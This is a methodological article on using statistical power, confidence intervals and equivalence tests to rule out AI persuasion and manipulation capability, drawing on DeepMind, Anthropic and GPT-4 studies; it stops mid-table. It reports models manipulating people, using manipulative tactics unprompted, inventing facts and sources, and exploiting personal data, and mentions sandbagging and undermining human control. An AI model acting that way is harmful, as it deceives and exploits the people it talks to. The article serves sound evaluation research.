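# Statistical power and equivalence testing for ruling out AI persuasion and deception capability

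## What does it mean to rule out a persuasion or deception capability?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause serious harm. The best-known examples are helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but some companies and regulators also look at persuasion and deception. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by talking or writing to them, and deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. Google DeepMind is particularly concerned about a form of persuasion called harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes this as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices, in contrast to rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest.

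When tests find nothing alarming, a developer may want to make a rule-out claim, which is a claim that the model's capability lies below a specified level of concern. The developer must define that level and measure the capability precisely enough to show that the model falls below it. Both are difficult for persuasion. King notes that evaluators have to measure subtle changes in how people think and act, and that these changes vary heavily with topic, culture and context.

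### Two kinds of test

In a randomised study, researchers record participants' views on a topic, then randomly assign each person to talk to the model or read control material. Afterwards they measure the views again, and often ask participants to make a decision, to see whether behaviour changed too. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance can explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

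In March 2026, Google DeepMind published results from nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without such instructions. The finance studies measured choices in simulated investment scenarios, and the health studies measured preferences among dietary supplements. The model was least successful at manipulating people on health, but success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a weak result on supplements is little evidence that the model would also be weak on investments.

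The same project distinguished efficacy, which is whether the model changes minds, from propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. A model that rarely manipulates anyone unprompted may still do it well when asked, so a claim to have ruled out the capability has to cover manipulation on request. Google DeepMind uses these evaluations on its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

In a social game, by contrast, a model faces another player, often a second AI model, and can win only by persuading or deceiving. A con game might give the model a fixed number of turns to talk its opponent into handing over money. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and must keep the others from working out who they are. The evaluator runs many rounds and reports the share the model won.

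Games between models cost little to run and harm no human participants. The second advantage matters because, according to King, Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. However, a win rate depends on the opponent as well as the persuader, and the same persuader will win more often against a gullible opponent than against a wary one. If the persuader refuses to play along, the evaluator may also record a loss that has little to do with its ability. Showing that a model rarely fools another model is therefore not enough, without further argument, to conclude that it could not fool people. Randomised studies also need further argument, since people in a controlled study may not behave as they would elsewhere, a limit that King acknowledges.

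### Three comparisons

The result of either test depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. Suppose the true rate at which people accept a view is 50 percent after reading neutral material, 55 percent after talking to a human persuader, 54 percent after talking to last year's model, and 55 percent after talking to this year's model. The effect of this year's model is then five percentage points compared with neutral material, zero compared with the human persuader, and one point compared with last year's model.

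A null result, in which researchers find no clear difference, is most reassuring when the model is compared with no persuasion at all. If the true difference were zero, the model would not be changing people's views on average in that setting, though it could still be winning over some people and repelling as many others. The meaning of the difference also depends on what the control group reads. With a neutral text, it includes everything the model did, including passing on plain facts. But if the control text itself argues for the view, the difference shows only what the conversation added, so a model could be as persuasive as a good leaflet and still produce a null result.

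When a model is compared with human persuaders, a null result suggests that it is about as persuasive as they are, which is much less reassuring. A model that matches people who persuade for a living, such as salespeople, canvassers and fraudsters, and can hold thousands of conversations at once may be a serious concern. It also matters who the humans were, since matching a volunteer who had ten minutes to prepare is easier than matching a professional.

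How much it matters that a model is as persuasive as a person depends on what a would-be manipulator can already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that evaluators should measure the risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has, including any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required. By that standard, a model no more convincing than a person could still add a good deal of risk. The primer also gives a reason to worry less. AI can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence requires an audience and access to platforms, which the model does not provide.

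When a new model is compared with an older one, a null result means only that the evaluators detected no gain. Concluding from this that the new model is safe relies on the evidence that the older model was safe, so the conclusion is weak if that evidence was weak. Small gains can also accumulate. If each generation were two points more persuasive than the last, and each study were too small to detect a two-point difference, five successive null results would be compatible with a rise of ten points.

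### What a threshold for manipulation looks like

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to taking extra precautions. Google DeepMind sets out its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The latest version it lists is 3.1, from April 2026. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who interact with it in high-stakes settings that the company has identified, and if additional expected harm "at severe scale" would reasonably result.

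The definition contains no numerical effect size. It does not specify how many people must change their minds, how far, on how many topics or for how long. Two evaluators could disagree about whether a five-point shift in investment choices was substantial, and the wording would not resolve their disagreement. Google DeepMind says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is nascent and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to warn that a model may soon cross one, but the framework gives no numerical alert threshold for manipulation either.

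A footnote defines "additional" harm, in this and the other misuse thresholds, as harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. That baseline excludes earlier chatbots but includes human persuaders, leaflets and advertising. A study that compares the model with neutral text therefore measures something somewhat different from the additional harm in the threshold.

Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of its capability levels to be an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a model reaches the manipulation level, the company calls for security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), safeguards on its use, and a safety case, meaning a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before external deployment. If the company mistakenly ruled out that level, it would not call for any of these measures.

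The nearest equivalent for deception is a lower-tier threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own deployment. A model reaches this threshold if its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so inconclusive evidence counts towards reaching it. The manipulation threshold instead requires a model to possess the capability, and doesn't specify what evaluators should conclude when they cannot tell.

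### Who else tracks manipulation

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. The first version had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three, and persuasion is not among them. In a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also listed five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not specify there which of these persuasion failed to meet. It put some abilities close to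 deception, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, in a separate group of research categories, for which it was still developing evaluations.

That was still the arrangement in November 2026, when the capability assessments in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it is now building. But the plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, and do not mention persuasion. For now, OpenAI's framework has no persuasion threshold that a rule-out claim could refer to.

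European rules go further. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. CSET reports that when the code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI voiced support, while Meta said it would not sign. Signatories must assess manipulation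 for the EU market even if their own frameworks have no category for it.

The code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. They must then add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. A word like "substantially" doesn't seem measurable until someone attaches a number to it. The company chooses that number, and outsiders may never see it, because CSET points out that signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions.

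A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and so skip some duties such as external evaluation, if among other conditions its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error". The European Commission text requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, because otherwise the rule would reward noisy benchmarks, on which almost any two models look alike. It protects less well against weak evidence about the reference model, which must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code's publication. A model that qualifies by its age needs only to be well understood by the signatory and to give no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

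### The statistical terms in one example

Suppose 100 people talk to a model and 55 of them end up accepting the view it argued for, while 100 others read neutral material and 50 of them accept the same view. An effect size is any measure of how big such a difference is. The simplest one here is the gap in percentage points, which is 55 minus 50, or 5 points. In relative terms, the increase from 50 to 55 is 10 percent.

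Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not, so they are 55/45, or 1.22, in the model group and 50/50, or 1, in the control group. The odds ratio is 1.22/1, or 1.22. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change they describe. CSIS cites a biology study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54 percent of the AI group succeeded, which is 2.7 times as many.

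A second study with 200 new people would not give exactly 55 and 50 again. The standard error describes how much the estimated gap would typically vary from one such study to the next. For two separate groups it comes from the two proportions and the group sizes:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{100}} \approx 0.071$$

The standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimated effect. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about −9 to +19 points. This is the range of effects compatible with the data, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The model might therefore dissuade a few people, or persuade nearly one extra person in five.

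The p-value, about 0.48 here, is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is nonsignificant. The p-value is not the probability that the model has no effect, because the calculation assumes it has none.

A false positive occurs when researchers declare an effect that does not exist, and a false negative occurs when they fail to detect a real one. The 0.05 cutoff limits false positives to about one in twenty studies where the true effect is zero. It does not limit false negatives, whose rate depends on the size of the study and of the true effect. With 100 people in each group and a true effect of 5 points, about nine in ten studies would be nonsignificant. The convention reflects the fact that in much of science a false positive is the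 more embarrassing mistake. In a safety test, a false positive leads to some unnecessary precautions, while a false negative can lead to the public release of a manipulative model without any precautions.

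## Why does a nonsignificant difference not show that a capability is absent?

Medical statisticians have warned against this inference for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the treatments work equally well, but usually the trial has only failed to show that they differ.

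One of their examples is a trial of two treatments, octreotide and sclerotherapy, for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reported a calculation suggesting that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, a trial that small would have had only a 5 percent chance of a significant result. That is also the false positive rate when the treatments do not differ, so a nonsignificant result was about equally likely either way. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

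Trials like this were common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from 1978–79 that had found no clear difference. Only 30 percent of them were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference in effectiveness. They also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients, only five of which found a significant benefit. When researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent, but the nonsignificant results had long delayed doctors' recognition of this. About half of research papers and conference presentations still make the mistake of treating a p-value above 0.05 as showing "no effect", according to a University of Oxford summary of a paper in PNAS.

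Altman and Bland thought it reasonable that doctors usually keep using the old treatment when a trial of a new one finds no significant difference. They were less comfortable with absence of evidence as a reason not to act on possible public hazards, such as pesticide residues in drinking water. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is more like testing the water, because the developer will release the model unless the tests find a problem.

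### Two studies with the same p-value

Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that the true effect is zero, so a large p-value cannot confirm that assumption. It means only that the data would be unsurprising if the effect were zero, and they might be just as unsurprising given a nonzero effect.

In the earlier example of 200 people, the model group was 5 points ahead of the control group and the p-value was 0.48. If the researchers instead test the assumption that the true gap is 10 points, the p-value is again 0.48, because the observed gap of 5 points is as far from 10 as it is from zero. The result is therefore as compatible with the model persuading an extra person in ten as it is with the model having no effect, so it doesn't prove that the model has no effect.

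A much larger study can produce the same p-value with a very different meaning. If each group has 10,000 people and the gap is half a point, the gap and its standard error are both a tenth as large as before, so the p-value doesn't change.

| | 100 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the view after talking to the model | 55% | 50.5% |
| Accept the view after neutral material | 50% | 50% |
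| Observed gap | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |
| p-value, assuming a true gap of zero | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| p-value, assuming a true gap of 10 points | 0.48 | effectively zero |
| 95% confidence interval | −9 to +19 points | −0.9 to +1.9 points |

Readers would need the confidence intervals to tell these studies apart, because the usual p-values alone would not distinguish them. A developer worried about a 10-point effect would learn almost nothing from the study of 200 people but could dismiss the worry after the study of 20,000. No p-value can show whether an effect of 1.9 points is also small enough to ignore.

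A nonsignificant result can be good evidence of absence if the study would almost certainly have detected the effect. Suppose someone thinks the true gap is equally likely to be zero or 5 points. With 100 people per group, a nonsignificant result would occur 95 percent of the time if the gap were zero and 89 percent of the time if it were 5 points. That result should raise the person's confidence in zero from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. With 10,000 per group, the study would almost never miss a 5-point gap, so a nonsignificant result should make the person almost certain that the gap is zero. Researchers can calculate how many participants they need before they start.

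### From "no significant difference" to "as persuasive as humans"

Persuasion researchers have also read nonsignificant results as proof of equality. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared arguments by several of its models with arguments by people on topics about which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated their support again. The human arguments shifted opinion the most on average, but the difference between them and those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not significant. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3 Opus was "roughly as persuasive as humans". Axios omitted "roughly" from its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans*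 (2024), although the article quoted the more careful statement that the arguments "don't statistically differ".

To show that two persuaders are about equal, researchers need a narrow confidence interval around zero for the difference between them, just as they need a narrow interval around zero to show that one persuader has no effect. Anthropic's study divided 3,832 participants among five models, the human writers and a control condition. Three people wrote an argument for each of 56 claims, and three readers rated each argument, which suggests about 500 ratings of human writing. Claude 3 Opus, with four prompts per claim, would have about 670. The error bars on Anthropic's chart extend one standard error each way, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval and make the estimates look more precise than they are. Anthropic also corrected its tests for multiple comparisons. This correction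 guards against false positives but makes nonsignificant results more likely, so it should not increase confidence that two persuaders are equal.

The loose reading made the model look more capable here, since the human arguments had scored higher. But a developer could have used the same result to reassure people that its model was no better than an ordinary writer. The result was also a poor basis for ruling out the capability because Anthropic averaged it over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt overall allowed models to invent facts and sources, and someone who wanted to mislead people would use that prompt rather than all four.

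*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* compares a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human persuaders who had incentives to succeed. Both tried to steer people towards particular answers in an online quiz, and the model was significantly more successful, whether it was arguing for correct answers or wrong ones. This suggests that "as persuasive as humans" was a poor guide to how later models would perform, though it doesn't prove that the 2024 study missed an advantage, because both the model and the task were different.

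### The Gemini 3 Pro manipulation study

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the evidence also included a nonsignificant difference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested the model for harmful manipulation. Although there are newer reports, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this one is useful because it gives group sizes, which readers can use to estimate the study's precision.

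The company recruited 610 people in the UK through the online research platform Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position and permitted to use manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated their opinion numerically before and after, and the researchers also measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The researchers compared the two groups using odds ratios.

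On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. The study found no significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind said the results "did not near alert thresholds" and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for manipulation.

In a separate automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind wrote that it "did not see evidence" that this made the newer model more effective. How reassuring this is depends on whether the human study was large enough to detect an increase in effectiveness.

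The report gives 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flashcard condition "for each model". It does not make clear whether each model had its own 421 people or 421 people were split between the two models, with about 210 each. A split would fit the study's total of 610, which is the sum of 421 and 189.

For a yes/no outcome near 50 percent, such as signing a petition, the standard error of the difference between the models would be about 4.9 points with 210 people per model and 3.4 points with 421 per model. The 95% interval would therefore extend about 10 points either side of the estimate with the smaller groups and 7 points with the larger ones. If Gemini 3 Pro persuaded 10 more people in every 100 than its predecessor, a study with the smaller groups would miss the difference nearly half the time, and one with the larger groups would miss it about one time in six. These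 figures are rough. Opinion scores usually carry more information than yes/no answers, so the study may have measured belief change more precisely. But the company tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, and if the 421 people were split among those versions too, the comparison was less precise than it would be with 210 people per model.

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore weak evidence that the newer model was no more manipulative. Google DeepMind also said that the results were nowhere near the alert thresholds. That could support a rule-out claim, because it compares the model with a level of concern rather than with zero. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the margin these thresholds create as a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will not reach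 the critical level either.

Google DeepMind also allows a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its own tests. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. It says it could not at first rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but further analysis satisfied it that the model had not. The rule rightly requires evidence that a model is below the critical level, so an inconclusive test leads to more caution.

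Outsiders can't check how the company applied the rule to manipulation, because the text of the Gemini 3 Pro report gives no numerical alert threshold, safety margin or interval for the difference between the models. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, published three months later, gives the highest odds ratio for belief change as 3.6, compared with a baseline without AI, and describes this as the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If half of the people reading flashcards had changed their beliefs, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 78 percent of those talking to the chatbot did so. This is a substantial effect, particularly if the comparison was again with material that itself argued a case.

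An odds ratio of 3.6 would also be quite uncertain in a study of this size. If half of the flashcard group changed their beliefs, the 95% interval would run from about 2.3 to 5.6 if the models shared the 421 people, and from about 2.5 to 5.2 if they did not. Either interval would be well below an alert threshold of 10, but both would include a threshold of 4, so the company could not rule out that the model had reached it even though the estimate was lower. Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the thresholds suggests something closer to the first case, but readers have to take that on trust. Because the estimates are this uncertain, matching values of 3.6 for the two models do not show that they are equally manipulative.

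Google DeepMind says in its framework that alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments as well as test results. The company may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This flexibility may be justified, but it makes publishing the threshold before the test more valuable.

### Significant for one model but not for another

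Researchers sometimes compare two models, or two versions of one model, with the same baseline and find a significant effect for only one of them. This doesn't show that the two differ, because the researchers haven't compared them with each other.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned 900 people in the United States to short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far people moved towards their opponent's side.

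With personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent (95% interval 26 to 161 percent) compared with a human opponent who had no such data. Without personal data, it raised the odds by 22 percent (interval −16 to +77 percent, p = 0.30). These two results alone do not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The intervals overlap a great deal, and the right test directly compares GPT-4 with and without personal data.

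Salvi and colleagues did report that test, with a p-value of 0.04, and concluded that GPT-4 was much more persuasive with the data. In September 2026 they corrected a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, but the interval ran from −3 to +128 percent. They now say that they cannot conclusively establish from this comparison that personalisation gives GPT-4 an extra advantage, probably because the groups were too small. They had not used a statistical method to choose the number of participants, and had only noted that it was similar to earlier studies.

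It would be just as wrong to conclude from the corrected p-value that personal data make no difference, because the interval includes both a slight disadvantage and a more than doubling of the odds. Suppose a developer found a significant effect for a model with personal data and a nonsignificant effect for the same model without the data. The developer might block access to the data and release the model as safe, even though the study had not shown that the model was less persuasive without them.

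The corrected paper still states that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. The estimates are consistent with this, since human debaters with the data did 16 percent worse than those without it, but that result was also nonsignificant. The claim is about the difference between GPT-4's gain and the human debaters' loss, and the correction includes no direct test of that difference.

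The 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper describe the same result for GPT-4 without personal data in three different ways. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, says that GPT-4 "still outperforms humans", though not significantly. The 2025 paper's results section says the evidence is insufficient to conclude that there was a difference, while its discussion describes GPT-4 and human opponents as "on par". Only the results section is right, because the confidence interval includes values for which GPT-4 is somewhat less persuasive than people and values for which it is much more persuasive.

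The same problem arises in smaller subgroups. On topics about which people held strong opinions, the effect of GPT-4 with personal data was no longer significant (p = 0.14). This does not show that firm opinions protect people. The estimate was still an increase of 64 percent, not far from the 81 percent for all debates, and the interval was very wide (−15 to +216 percent) because the subgroup contained only a third of the debates.

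### Power calculations after the result

A researcher with a nonsignificant result may calculate the study's power afterwards to support the conclusion that there is no effect. If the study had high power and still found no significant effect, the reasoning goes, there probably isn't one. Often, though, the researcher calculates the power to detect an effect of the size the study observed, which statisticians call observed power.

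Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, proved that observed power is determined entirely by the p-value. For an ordinary test with a cutoff of 0.05, a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50 percent, and higher p-values correspond to lower power. A nonsignificant result therefore always has low observed power, so a researcher can never truthfully argue that a study found nothing despite high observed power. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment, and at least two journals had policies asking for it.

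Observed power can be misleading, as the invented studies of 200 and 20,000 people show. Both have a p-value of 0.48, so both have observed power of 11 percent. Anyone relying on that figure would dismiss both as too weak to be informative, even though the larger one excludes any effect above 1.9 points.

It is better to calculate power for an effect that would matter, whatever the study found, but Hoenig and Heisey argue that this can also mislead once the data are in. In one of their examples, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is just over 1, which we can treat as percentage points of persuasion. The result is narrowly nonsignificant, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The data do not rule out a true effect of 4 points, which is inside the interval, even though the study had about a 97% chance of detecting an effect that large. The high power alone might suggest that such an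 effect is very unlikely, but the power calculation does not take into account the estimate, which was well above zero and almost significant.

The same reasoning can rank studies in the wrong order. Suppose two studies of the same size both find a nonsignificant 2-point effect, but one has less noisy data. That study provides stronger evidence that the effect is real, because 2 points is further from zero relative to the noise. But it also had more power, so this reasoning would treat it as stronger evidence that the effect is absent. Hoenig and Heisey recommend instead using confidence intervals or an equivalence test, which directly tests whether the data exclude an effect large enough to matter.

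Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculations made after a study are not automatically invalid, and that critics have been too quick to treat calculations made in advance as always desirable and later ones as suspect. That seems right when the effect size does not come from the study's own result. The estimate that the Gemini 3 Pro study could miss a 10-point difference nearly half the time isn't circular, because it uses only the group sizes and a difference chosen for illustration. It is a reasonable check when a company publishes only group sizes and a statement about significance, but it is a poor substitute for the confidence interval, which also takes account of what the study found.

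## How many participants does a persuasion study need?

A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers can calculate it before recruiting anyone. Power depends on the size of the effect, how much people's responses vary, the number of participants and the cutoff for significance.

### The detection formula

Suppose two groups of *n* people each rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, one group after talking to a model and the other after a neutral chat. The ratings in each group have a standard deviation σ, which is roughly how far a typical rating is from the group's average. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/*n*).

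With the usual 5 percent cutoff, the gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap is about as likely to fall below the true gap as above it, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would detect it only half the time. For 80 percent power, the conventional target, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. If δ is the true gap, this means:

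$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Writing *d* for δ/σ, the gap in standard deviations, and solving for *n* gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The formula gives about 390 people per group for a *d* of 0.2 and 1,570 for a *d* of 0.1. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*). If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects are 5 and 2.5 points on the 0–100 scale.

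The same equation gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with 80 percent power. This effect equals 2.8 standard errors. With 100 people per group, that is a *d* of 0.4, or 10 points on this scale. A study sometimes detects smaller effects, and it misses an effect of this size one time in five.

For yes/no outcomes, the proportions themselves determine the variability. Suppose a model raises the share of people who accept a view from 50 to 60 percent. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true gap is only 1.43 standard errors. A significant increase requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which would occur in about 30 percent of such studies. The other 70 percent would miss the effect. For 80 percent power, the researchers would need about 385 people per group. With 100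 per group, the minimum detectable effect at that power is about 19 points.

A target of 80 percent power may be too low when a missed effect could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Raising the target to 90 or 95 percent changes the 15.7 in the formula to 21 or 26, so a *d* of 0.2 would require 525 or 650 people per group. Evaluators who can't recruit that many could relax the significance cutoff instead. With a cutoff of 0.20, a study of 100 people per group would detect the rise from 50 to 60 percent 56 percent of the time, but it would also flag one in five models that had no effect. That might be acceptable for a first screen if a positive result only triggered a larger study. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the cutoff stricter, and a cutoff of 0.01 requires about 50 percent more people.

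These are the numbers for detecting an effect, and a study meant to rule one out needs a related calculation of its own.

### What changes the number

Researchers can often reduce the required sample most by measuring opinions both before and after the conversation. Someone who starts at 80 will probably finish near 80 in either group, so much of the variation in final ratings comes from differences in starting opinion. Adjusting for the starting rating removes that variation and multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the sample by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. Subtracting the first rating from the second is less efficient because it multiplies the sample by 2 − 2*r*, which gives no reduction at a correlation of 0.5 and increases the required sample below that.

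Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between first and second measurements across 20 health trials, with the measurements taken between a week and two years apart. Survey experiments usually take both measurements in one sitting, and the correlation can be much higher. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an estimate that detecting a *d* of 0.2 takes around 1,000 people in total without a starting measure and 200 to 600 with one. Those reductions correspond to correlations between about 0.63 and 0.89.

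Many researchers have avoided asking for opinions twice because people who have just stated an opinion may feel that they should stick to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking twice shrank effects slightly. They still recommend it in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. I expect the same to hold for persuasion tests, but the bias makes a model look less persuasive than it is, so anyone claiming to rule out persuasion capability should allow for it.

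The required sample size depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of exercises for shoulder pain in which the researchers first calculated that they needed 91 patients per group. They reduced this to 34 after a pilot study of 24 patients suggested less variation, and they assumed a correlation of 0.5. If those assumptions had been too optimistic, the trial would have been too small.

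Turning a rating into a yes/no outcome discards information. If researchers record only whether each person is above or below the midpoint, they need about 615 people per group to detect an effect they could have detected with 390 using the full ratings. Some outcomes, such as signing a petition, are yes/no by nature. They may still be worth the extra participants, since a signature is closer than a rating to the behaviour that worries evaluators.

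Estimates for subgroups are much less precise than estimates for the full sample. If a quarter of the participants initially oppose the view, the minimum detectable effect among them is twice as large as for the full sample. Showing that the effect differs between two subgroups is even harder. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, with two equal subgroups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. If that difference is also half as large as the overall effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the study needs 16 times as many people to detect it with the same power. A finding that a model is "no more persuasive with vulnerable people" would therefore usually require a very large study.

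Researchers also have to allow for dropout. They usually divide the required sample by the share of participants expected to stay, as *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* sets out, so 390 people per group becomes about 490 if a fifth will drop out. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that can arise when dropout depends on the treatment. For example, if people who find a manipulative chatbot annoying quit, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was.

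Participants who stay but never receive the treatment increase the required sample size more than dropouts do. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, shows that if only half of the treatment group receives the treatment, the study needs four times as many people. In a persuasion study, this could happen if the model refuses to argue its side in half of the conversations. The average effect would halve, and a sample planned for the full effect would be far too small.

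Uneven groups also make a comparison less precise than even groups with the same total number of people. The Gemini 3 Pro study had 421 people in the chatbot group and 189 in the flashcard group. Comparing these 610 people is about as precise as comparing 522 people split evenly.

### Persuaders and topics are samples too

Suppose a study compares a model with 20 human persuaders, each of whom talks to 50 people. The 1,000 human conversations are not independent evidence of how persuasive humans are, because people who talk to the same skilled persuader will tend to be persuaded more than average. Each persuader's conversations form a cluster, and the intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. The ICC is 0 if it makes no difference which persuader someone talks to, and 1 if everyone who talks to the same persuader ends up with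 the same opinion.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the required sample. With *m* conversations per persuader, it is:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

J-PAL gives the example of clusters of 50 and an ICC of 0.07. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.07, or 4.43, so the 1,000 conversations carry as much information as 226 independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With the same ICC, it depends far more on the number of persuaders than on the number of conversations:

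| Human persuaders | Conversations each | Total conversations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
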